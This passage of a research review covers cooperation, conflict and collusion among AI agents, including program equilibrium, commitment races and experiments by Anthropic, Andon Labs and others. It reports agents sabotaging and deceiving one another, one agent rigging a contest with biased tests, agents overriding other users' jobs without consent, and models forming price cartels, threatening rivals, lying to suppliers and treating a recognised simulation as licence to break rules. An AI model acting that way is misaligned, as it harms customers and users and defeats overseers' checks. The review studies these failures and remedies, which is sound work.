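Duclaux and colleagues checked these results by computer, using about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by Claude models. In their other problems, Critch and colleagues ask for a more direct proof of Löb's theorem, a DUPOC that runs on an ordinary computer, and ways to calculate how long the proofs must be. They also ask when DUPOCs would lead a whole population to reward cooperation that is easy to verify, and how to design a similar program for a game with three actions.

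### Copies and lost memory

Even if two agents can't read each other's code, they may know that they are copies. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma believes that its copy will make the same move with probability m. Its expected payoff is 3m if it cooperates and m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m if it defects, so cooperating looks better when m is above 5/7, or about 71%.

This reasoning holds under evidential decision theory, in which an agent's own choice counts as evidence about the copy's choice. It fails under causal decision theory, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. Philosophers have argued about this since Robert Nozick described the conflict in 1969. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the philosophical work gives little guidance on building agents that cooperate with their copies, although some learning methods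 do lead to evidential behaviour. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea to agents that are merely similar. Whether real copies of a model choose alike has to be tested empirically.

Memory loss raises a related puzzle, which philosophers call the Sleeping Beauty problem. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version, a car has an AI that wakes up when the driver gets into serious trouble and does not remember earlier awakenings. Half of drivers are good and cause one such emergency, and half are bad and cause two. When the AI wakes up, how likely is it that the driver is good? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because half of drivers are good. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because only one in three awakenings involves a good driver. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that the same literature applies to an agent that knows it is one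 of several identical copies.

The best choice depends on the decision theory as well as the probability. Suppose half the drivers are good, and handing control back is worth 3 with a good driver and −2 each time with a bad one, which happens twice. Always handing back control is then worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 4 = −0.5 on average over all cars, so the AI should keep control.

- A thirder who uses causal decision theory calculates ⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 2 = −⅓ and correctly keeps control.
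- A halfer who uses causal decision theory calculates ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = +0.5 and wrongly hands it back.
- A halfer who uses evidential decision theory assumes that it will make the same choice at both awakenings with a bad driver. It calculates ½ × 3 − ½ × 4 = −0.5 and keeps control.

A designer therefore has to choose an agent's decision theory together with its way of assigning probabilities. Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude that, as a first approximation, thirders should use causal decision theory and halfers should use evidential decision theory.

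### What simulation can and cannot achieve

An agent that might be in a simulation has a reason to behave well. Suppose Ann can give Ben $10, which triples to $30 on the way, and Ben can then send back $15 or keep everything. Ben gains by keeping everything, so Ann sends nothing and both miss out. But if Ben is a program that Ann can simulate, it has to consider that it may be inside her simulation, where keeping the money would lead Ann to send nothing in reality.

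*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies games in which one player can pay to simulate another. Suppose Ann can pay $1 to learn exactly what Ben will do. In one equilibrium, Ann simulates Ben half the time and otherwise trusts him, and Ben sends back the $15 with probability 90%. Ann gets 0.9 × 5 − 1 = $3.50 on average if she simulates, and 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = $3.50 if she doesn't. Ben averages $15 whether he plans to send the money back or cheat. Both do much better than without simulation, but some cheating remains, because if Ben never cheated, Ann would stop paying for simulations and he could then cheat safely.

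Simulation doesn't always help. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that predicts its opponent's move and plays a best response will still defect. In matching pennies, a player whose opponent can simulate it exactly loses every round.

Simulation also fails as a deterrent if the agent can recognise it. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a regulator that places copies of trading agents in a simulated exchange and fines those that use a harmful strategy. If the strategy earns $100 in the real market and the fine is $1,000, an agent should avoid it when the chance of being in the simulation is above 1/11. An agent that can tell the two apart will use the strategy only in the real market.

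### Threats and commitment races

Fixing an agent's behaviour in code can make it easier to share information. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* describes programs that reveal private information under set conditions. Bill's agent, for example, could reveal his maximum price of $10,000 only if Sara's agent reveals her minimum of $7,000. But code also makes threats credible, and Dafoe and colleagues list coercion among the dangers of cooperative abilities.

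In the car sale, whoever first commits to an agent whose code the other can read gets the better deal. Sara's threat to refuse $7,500 next week was empty because she would accept in the end. If Bill can read her agent's code and see that it will refuse, the threat works. He pays $9,000 now, which raises Sara's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers his from 2 to 1. Bill could instead commit first by showing Sara an agent that will never pay $9,000 and will only come back with an offer of $7,500. Her best reply is then to ask for $8,000.

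Each therefore has a reason to commit before reading the other's code. If both do, Sara asks $9,000, Bill counters with $7,500 and she refuses. She gets 0 and he gets −1, which is worse for both than either deal. Researchers call this a commitment race, in which agents have an incentive to act before they have thought about the situation.

One proposed response is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every player at least as well off whatever the agents would otherwise have done, so nobody needs to predict who would have backed down. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) constructs such improvements through "renegotiation", in which the programs work out what they would do by default and, if the result is wasteful, switch to one that is better for both. Bill's and Sara's programs could agree to skip the week's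 wait whenever it would end in deadlock. Bill would then get 0 instead of −1, and Sara would still get 0.

The guarantee holds only if the default programs stay the same. Suppose the agents instead agreed to sell at $8,000 whenever they would have deadlocked. Bill would then have no reason to back down, and Sara would lose her chance of getting $9,000, so she might reject the agreement. Even skipping the wait makes deadlock less bad for Bill, which gives him slightly more reason to hold out.

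Surrogate goals are a special case meant to leave the bargaining unchanged. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to delete a firm's records, worth $100,000, unless the firm's agent pays $20,000, and the agent pays 70% of the time. Each threat costs the firm 0.7 × 20,000 + 0.3 × 100,000 = $44,000 on average. Now suppose the firm makes its agent value a worthless dummy file as much as the records. If the blackmailer threatens the dummy file instead, the agent still pays 70% of the time, so the blackmailer expects the same $14,000. But the firm loses only $14,000 on average, because losing the dummy file costs it nothing.

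*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) stresses that the blackmailer must believe the agent really cares about the dummy file. The paper considers agents that respond to ordinary threats just as before, so the firm loses nothing if the blackmailer ignores the dummy. But a harmless threat may also be safer to make, which could attract more blackmailers. In this example, the firm would be worse off if it received more than about three times as many threats.

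### Language models that write and read programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked language models to read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and still 84.2% when random strings replaced all the names in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. An error rate of about one in eight is high for an agent that would lose money by trusting the wrong program.

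In a second experiment, Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid. It wrote ten versions of each program, and saw the opponent's previous program before each revision. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone (the cooperative agents), and some to deceive where that helped. All three types did best against the cooperative agents but exploited them only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types spread, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could prevail.

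These results provide little evidence about program equilibrium in the strict sense, because after the first version the programs mostly stopped examining their opponent's code and responded to its moves, as tit for tat does. In a ten-round game, that can produce cooperation without either program reading the other's code. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) also has language models develop rival programs, but it doesn't test cooperation because it uses Core War, a game where programs try to destroy each other.

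### How far real agents fit the theory

Anyone who has a language model's weights can copy the model and run it, but nobody can tell from those billions of numbers whether it will cooperate. Proving that it will would be harder still, which is why Cooper and colleagues favour simulation. But simulating an agent accurately also requires its prompt, memory and tools, which its owner may keep private. Simulation is also slow. If an agent takes ten minutes to decide, a chain of 100 simulations takes almost 17 hours.

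Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that have only partial information about their opponents. Each program receives a signal giving the probability that it is facing each of eight programs, and it cooperates if it is confident enough that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. If the signal removed 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was only 14% when programs required 50% confidence, and when they required 100%, they had to know exactly which program they faced. These sharp thresholds depend on assumed outcomes for two pairings of programs, which nobody has proved.

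They also proved that partial information about a program is useless if players can deviate without being detected. If Ann can always replace her program with one that looks the same to Ben's program but acts differently, the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, so both players defect. Knowing which company trained Ann's model therefore doesn't help Ben if a private prompt can change what the model does. Tests have the same weakness if the model can tell them apart from real use.

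The theory fits better when a language model writes a short program and its owner commits to running it. Other agents can read such a program. Cooper and colleagues mention smart contracts, programs that carry out agreements automatically, as a possible case. The owner still has to show that the published program is the one in use, and the commitment covers only the decisions the program makes.

Program equilibrium also assumes that rational designers choose the programs. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that this doesn't explain how an agent could itself learn to choose a cooperative program. They cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms ended up defecting even though the players could read each other's programs.

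## Why do AI agents fail to coordinate, or fight?

Programs that can read each other's code can sometimes cooperate where people couldn't, but most agents can't do this, and many work badly together even when they share a goal. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide such failures into three kinds:

- Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together.
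- Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that they could have improved for at least one of them without hurting any other. This covers wars and lawsuits, but also mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.
- Collusion happens when agents cooperate where they should compete, usually at someone else's expense.

In one example of miscoordination, two driving agents built on GPT-3.5 had to clear a path for an ambulance. One had learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for agents without this training. In GovSim, a 2024 test that illustrates conflict, language models shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models used up the resource in nearly half of all runs.

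Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect the same of conflict, because it comes from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents may pursue those more effectively. They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't, and may have reasons to hide them.
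- Network effects: a small change in a few agents or connections alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training and competition favour agents with undesirable habits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops.
- Commitment and trust: agents can't make promises that others believe.
- Emergent agency: a group develops goals or abilities that none of its members has.
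- Multi-agent security: groups of agents create new weaknesses and new kinds of attack.

### Why rational parties fight

Fighting is puzzling because it wastes resources that the parties could have shared. Suppose two sides dispute $100. Each has a half chance of winning a fight, and fighting costs each of them $10, so each side gets 0.5 × $100 − $10 = $40 on average if they fight. Both do better with any split that gives the first side between $40 and $60. In general, if the first side wins with probability p, and the two sides' costs are c₁ and c₂ as fractions of the prize, both prefer to settle whenever the first side's share is between p − c₁ and p + c₂.

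*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that the usual explanations for war don't account for why the two sides fail to find a deal they would both prefer to fighting. It gives two main reasons why rational parties might fail to find one.

One reason agents fight is private information. Suppose each side has private evidence that it would win 75% of the time. Each then expects $65 from fighting, after costs, and no split of $100 gives both sides that much. They could compare their evidence and agree on the odds, but each side gets a better deal if it seems stronger than it is, so neither can trust what the other says.

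The same problem arises when both sides agree on the odds but one doesn't know the other's cost of fighting. Suppose the first side makes a final demand, and only the second side knows whether fighting would cost it $10 or $30. The second side will settle for $40 if its cost is $10, and for $20 if its cost is $30. A demand for $60 is safe, while a demand for $80 leads to a fight if the cost is $10. If the first side expects $40 from a fight and thinks there is a 60% chance that the second side's cost is $30, demanding $80 brings it 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = $64 on average. It therefore makes the larger demand, and they fight 40% of the time. The second side can't prevent this by saying that its cost is low, because it would say so in either case. Costly signals such as mobilising troops are more convincing, but Fearon notes that they can also raise the risk of war.

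The other reason is that a side may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose the first side will be stronger next year, when it would win 80% of the time and could reopen any settlement. Fighting next year would bring it $80 − $10 = $70, so it won't accept less, and the second side can expect at most $30. Fighting now gives the second side $40. Both would prefer a lasting split of $55 and $45 to fighting now, but the first side can't be trusted to honour it, so the second side attacks.

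An advantage from striking first has a similar effect. If whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time, each side can expect $60 from attacking first, and no split of $100 gives each side enough to deter it from attacking. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) credit Robert Powell with showing that this is equivalent to a large and sudden shift in power, but they object that commitment theories of this kind don't explain how fighting resolves the problem.

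Fearon also considers disputes over something the parties can't divide, such as a throne, but finds this explanation less convincing because one party could compensate the other or they could draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. The parties could toss a coin and avoid the losses from fighting if they could trust the loser to accept the result.

Software agents have some ways around these problems, such as disclosing information conditionally or binding themselves in code, as described earlier. But Hammond and colleagues point out that bargaining fails because of the parties' incentives, so making agents more capable in general may not prevent these failures.

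### Groups with a shared task

In one test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 AI agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and discussed their work on a shared forum. When the agents ran on the Claude model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), or about ten per million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a particular part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. Much of the group's advantage came from its freedom to choose where to look. About half of its findings were outside the core folders that the independent agents had to search, and within those folders the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token.

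Writing a program together is harder than searching for flaws, because each change can break another agent's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. In the 80-agent groups, agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but got few accepted, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by staying out of one another's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got their changes accepted. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

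*CooperBench* (2026) found a similar problem with pairs of coding agents. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of one agent doing both parts, according to the project page. The agents used up to a fifth of their budget on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate. These models are more than a year old, but Anthropic's results show that newer ones still have trouble coordinating.

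Agents can also fail to combine what they know. In a "hidden profile" task, the facts that everyone has point to the wrong choice. Suppose four agents all know the same two good points about one job candidate, and each also knows a different good point about a second candidate. Every agent sees the first candidate ahead by two to one, but together they know four good points about the second. In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options and then voted. Across 400 discussions per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

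Anthropic also had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Simply making an agent more sceptical would help it deal with the lying scout, but it would do worse in the hidden-profile discussion, where more trust in a lone dissenter would help.

### A dispute over one program

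In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, locked one another out and disguised what they were doing. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never settled. 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent took control by force before giving it back. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide.

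Fearon's account fits part of this dispute, because the agents didn't know one another's instructions and couldn't easily divide a program that was supposed to be in one language. In several runs, instead of dividing it, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version performed best. The agent writing in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result, which ended the fight, but they did so by abandoning what their users had asked for.

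A LessWrong post linking to the study notes that it isn't clear whether Mythos 5 makes truces because it is more capable or because Anthropic trained it to cooperate. Knowing which would help predict whether other companies' models will improve in the same way.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied milder disputes, in which users compete for a resource but could reach a useful compromise. They compared a single agent that served all the users with teams in which each user had their own agent. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, 74 of which make up a benchmark called MAMUBench. There were four environments:

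- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of AI tokens that is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers want their corrections added to a program before a release deadline.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, which has to move routine patients to make room.
- A group places a shared food order or books a trip, and one member has a special request.

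The table gives results for the first three when team agents could message one another. For the budget and the release, scores are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Environment | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
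|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Release deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons. With the token budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents acted too freely, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a better total sometimes meant a worse result for particular users.

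Claude teams did better at every size when they had a leader with no jobs of its own. When Paliskara and colleagues told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the single agent, but teams serving 16 still fell short. A clear order of priority also solved most of the release problem. Teams that had the order, a leader and an instruction to drop the least important correction reached 97% of the best value. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the order alone.

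At the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. When scenarios split a patient's details across several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent had all the details in 80% of the cases the team missed. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day, while Sonnet 5 agents tended to suggest a waiting list or other care. In runs that allow a direct comparison, Opus 5 teams succeeded less often with messaging (69.5%) than without it (81.0%), perhaps because the shared patient notes already contained enough information.

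Paliskara and colleagues then told the clinic agents to insist on same-day appointments, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. These rates are higher than the single agent's, but the single agent didn't have the extra instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that a team would do better if both had them.

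Timing was a large part of the problem in the group orders and bookings. The agent that completed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but had read it beforehand in only 47% to 67% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73.1% of the time, compared with 45.5% in a plain rerun. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. Having a leader, which can set priorities, had helped with the token budget. But allowing only a leader to complete the order had almost no effect, since a leader can also place an order before reading its messages.

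### Which explanation fits

Anthropic attributes coordination failures partly to the agents' similarity. When 30 copies of a model started work on the game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate working copy of the code) the same name. In another experiment, agents competing to run jobs on a limited system all kept resending their requests, up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

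Similarity hurts when agents need to do different things. Two agents that must take different jobs without communicating will clash half the time if each tosses a coin, and every time if they are copies that always make the same choice. Similarity helps when agents need to match, as in the lever game described earlier, but it doesn't reliably produce cooperation. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the copies all defected at the same time, although some decision theorists argue that similar agents should cooperate. Similarity also can't explain why some models fought over the program while others made peace, since every group in that experiment consisted of copies.

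Another explanation is that agents lack the institutions that help people work together, such as reputations, courts and agreed procedures. The remedies in *Worse Together* support this, but they also show that an institution helps only if it addresses the particular failure. The chief executive in Anthropic's game experiment didn't help much, and neither did the leader in the group orders.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested institutions in a simulated town where agents built on xAI's Grok could steal, attack one another and set fire to buildings. When the system checked every action and refused forbidden ones, it blocked 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs, and none succeeded. Punishment worked less well. In one study, a punished agent typically committed another crime within a simulated hour. Most of those crimes came from a single agent whose prompt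 encouraged them, so the result is weak evidence about punishment in general.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested what happens when the organisation running the system cheats. It let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. When every organisation could check the records for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes or false convictions in ten runs. The researchers designed the record-keeping system they tested, but they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

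A third explanation is that agents follow their instructions too literally. This fits the dispute over the program, where a person would probably have asked why two colleagues had conflicting orders. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents with fixed roles kept working on their own part when they should have asked for clarification. Performance was worst when instructions were moderately ambiguous. Agents knew what to do when instructions were clear and were free to adapt when they were very vague, but partial instructions got in the way of adapting.

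Literal obedience explains the fighting better than the inactivity. The agents that never used the token budget and the clinic agents that put patients on a waiting list did too little for their users. Making agents less persistent could therefore reduce fights but make these failures worse. Training agents to resist exploitation by others may also make them cling to their own goals, a related difficulty that Anderson raises in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

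Of the three explanations, missing institutions has the most direct support, because results improved when researchers added rules and procedures. But the best models also did much better than older ones in the hidden-profile task and the dispute over the program without any new institution, so some failures that seem to come from missing institutions may come from missing skills or dispositions.

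Most of this evidence comes from groups of copies of the same model in simulated settings. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less alike, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. That should reduce identical mistakes but could cause more clashes between conventions, like the one between the two driving agents. Language models helped write every scenario in *Worse Together*. Claude models judged which interference lacked consent and which claims were invented, and their judgments were not checked against those of human judges.

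The comparison with a single agent also depends on users being honest. In the token-budget experiment, each user described their jobs' real importance, and the single agent could read all the descriptions. Real users who share a budget have a reason to exaggerate if they can call a job urgent without penalty. A single agent would then need rules that give users a reason to be honest, and some users might not trust it with their private information.

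## When do AI agents collude?

Agents can also cooperate at the expense of outsiders. For example, three sellers who hold the price of a $1.50 drink at $3 are colluding against their customers. Their collusion is explicit if they agree on the price, and tacit if, without any agreement, each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate against a cut. Customers pay the same either way, but competition law treats the two very differently.

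### When a cartel holds together

Suppose n sellers offer identical products and customers always buy from the cheapest. If all the sellers charge the monopoly price, they split a total profit of M equally each round, so each gets M/n. A seller who charges a cent less gets nearly all of M that round, but the others then drop their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit after that.

The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar earned next round. It is below 1 because of interest and because the market may not last. A seller who stays in the cartel can expect

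M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = M/(n(1 − δ)),

while a seller who cheats gets M. Staying is at least as good if n(1 − δ) ≤ 1, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The threshold is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three and 7/8 for eight.

Suppose M is $24 and δ is 0.8. With three sellers, each earns $8 a round by colluding, which is worth 8/0.2 = $40 in total. That is more than the $24 a seller would gain by cheating once, so colluding is more profitable. With eight sellers, each earns $3 a round, which is worth $15 in total, so cheating is more profitable.

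Software can meet this condition easily. At 10% annual interest, sellers that change prices daily have a discount factor of about 0.9997, which by this formula could sustain a cartel of more than 3,000 sellers. In practice, the sellers also have to notice price cuts and settle on a price. Selling at cost forever is also an equilibrium, so meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that agents will collude.

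### Simple learning programs

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether learning programs would collude without being instructed to. Two programs sold competing products. Each estimated the long-run profit from each of 15 possible prices, given both sellers' previous prices, and experimented less over time. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make compared with competing sellers. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both returned to high prices over the next several rounds. In one setting, the sellers' share of the extra monopoly profit fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

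Critics object that the programs learned far too slowly, needing about 850,000 rounds on average, or more than 2,300 years at one price change a day. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the real market and rivals would differ from the simulated ones. The market in the study was also artificial, with stable demand, no new competitors and sellers that all learned the same way. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that such programs may settle on high prices because they stop experimenting too early, without having learned to punish price cuts.

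Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that where two German petrol stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. But they had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how the stations set prices.

### Language models that set prices

Language models can collude within a few hundred rounds, rather than hundreds of thousands. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in a market like Calvano's. The agents saw past prices and sales and could leave notes for themselves, but they couldn't communicate with each other. They were told to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. They still charged more than competing sellers would, and how much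 more depended on small differences in the prompt's wording. Agents told that undercutting a rival brings more sales charged less than agents whose prompt stressed long-run profit. The researchers traced part of the effect to the agents' reasoning about the risk of starting a price war.

Anthropic's August 2026 study included a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought a product at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. In some runs, the agents could message one another privately. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

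The private messages are clear evidence of explicit collusion. The matched prices are weaker evidence of tacit collusion, because competing sellers with equal costs would also end up at the same price, close to the wholesale price of 10. Anthropic's account doesn't include how high the matched prices were or what happened after a seller cut its price, and both are needed to distinguish tacit collusion from competition.

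### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by Andon Labs, several models run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each tries to maximize its own earnings, and they can email one another. In one game, described by TechCrunch and quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each paid $1.50 for a drink. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then charged $2.14. If customers buy 300 drinks and choose the cheapest, each machine earns $65 when all three charge $2.15, but a machine that alone charges $2.14 earns $192 until the others respond.

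In 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel, and Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview later did the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gives a partial explanation. Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty, and it left that training out of Opus 4.8.

Price-fixing continued with the new model, although Anderson writes that the bad behaviour then disappeared. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined cartels, but less often. In one game it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. Other misconduct, such as lying about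 refunds, did disappear.

The change was costly. In the single-player version of the test, Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 at its highest reasoning setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 lost far more money to fraudulent suppliers and negotiated worse prices. The gap was smaller at a lower reasoning setting, $5,787 against $7,971, so the missing training may not fully explain the difference.

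Later models varied widely in how readily they colluded. In the five games that Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes, Claude Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 always refused. In Andon's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

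Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, though it still lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either.

Capability therefore doesn't inevitably lead to collusion, but these games can't show which part of a model's training prevents it. The models differed in many ways besides the training that Anthropic removed, and they faced different opponents. Many also recognised that they were in a simulation, and some used this to justify breaking the rules.

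### Collusion inside a team

Agents can also collude when they are all supposed to serve the same goal. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, tested this with teams that scheduled meetings, divided up software tasks or moved patients and supplies between hospitals. They looked for collusion in two ways:

- The "coalition advantage" is the average regret of the outsiders minus that of the suspected colluders, where regret is what an agent could have gained by changing its choice alone. If two colluders could each have gained 1 point and the other agents 3 points each, the advantage is 2.
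- GPT-5.4 read the agents' messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents in each team a secret channel, without telling them to use it for anything improper, and compared these teams with teams that had only a public channel. The coalition advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models. The researchers conclude that most models tend to collude unprompted, but this count is weak evidence. If the secret channel had no effect, each model's score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and at least 11 of the 19 would rise about a third of the time. The message score rose by at least a point for only two models.

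When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the coalition advantage rose for 15 models, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The message score also rose by at least a point for 15 models. But the relation between the two measures across models was weak and slightly negative. Some agents gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious, while others planned to collude and then made ordinary choices, a pattern the researchers call collusion "on paper". An auditor who checks only messages or only actions will miss some cases.

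Collusion did more damage when the coalition controlled something that others needed. In the hospital test, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies most reliably achieved their aims, including sabotage. Groups of only department agents had fewer ways to influence the result. Persuasion also helped colluders, especially when they presented a poor choice as good for the listener. Claiming authority or trading favours sometimes backfired, because the colluders grew bolder and both took the task that suited them best.

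### Remedies

Closing private channels is the simplest market rule, but Anthropic's agents kept matching prices without them. Another is to make cheating on the cartel more profitable. If one of n sellers can undercut the cartel and keep the whole market for m rounds before the others respond, the cartel holds only if the discount factor δ is at least (1 − 1/n)^(1/m). For three sellers, this threshold rises from 0.67 when m is 1 to 0.82 when m is 2. Patient sellers are harder to deter. If the three discount profits at 10% a year, a cheater would have to keep the market for more than four years to make the cartel fail.

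Online marketplaces can do something similar with rules that show customers the sellers that have cut their prices. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) found that such rules can help customers even when sellers are very patient. In their simulations with learning algorithms, the rules sometimes worked only if they took past prices into account.

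Using varied models might also help reduce collusion, which Anthropic attributes partly to agents behaving alike. One seller that refuses to join, as GPT-5.5 did, can undercut the rest. But Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 come from three companies and still agreed on a minimum price, so variety isn't enough if every model is willing to collude. Nakamura and colleagues mostly used teams built on a single model, and the Arena games don't compare mixed groups with single-model groups, so neither measures how much variety helps.

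Auditors can look for collusion in the prices themselves. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test based on regret. In the earlier example, each of three colluding sellers earns $8 a round but could earn almost $24 by undercutting the others, so its regret is nearly $16. A seller in a competitive market has little or no regret. The test works because regret ignores the retaliation that undercutting would provoke, and fear of that retaliation is what stops colluding sellers from undercutting each other. The auditor has to estimate the seller's costs and how much it would have sold at other prices.

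Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the secret channel and checking agents' claims against shared records each significantly reduced collusion in teams. But agents may hide their coordination from observers.

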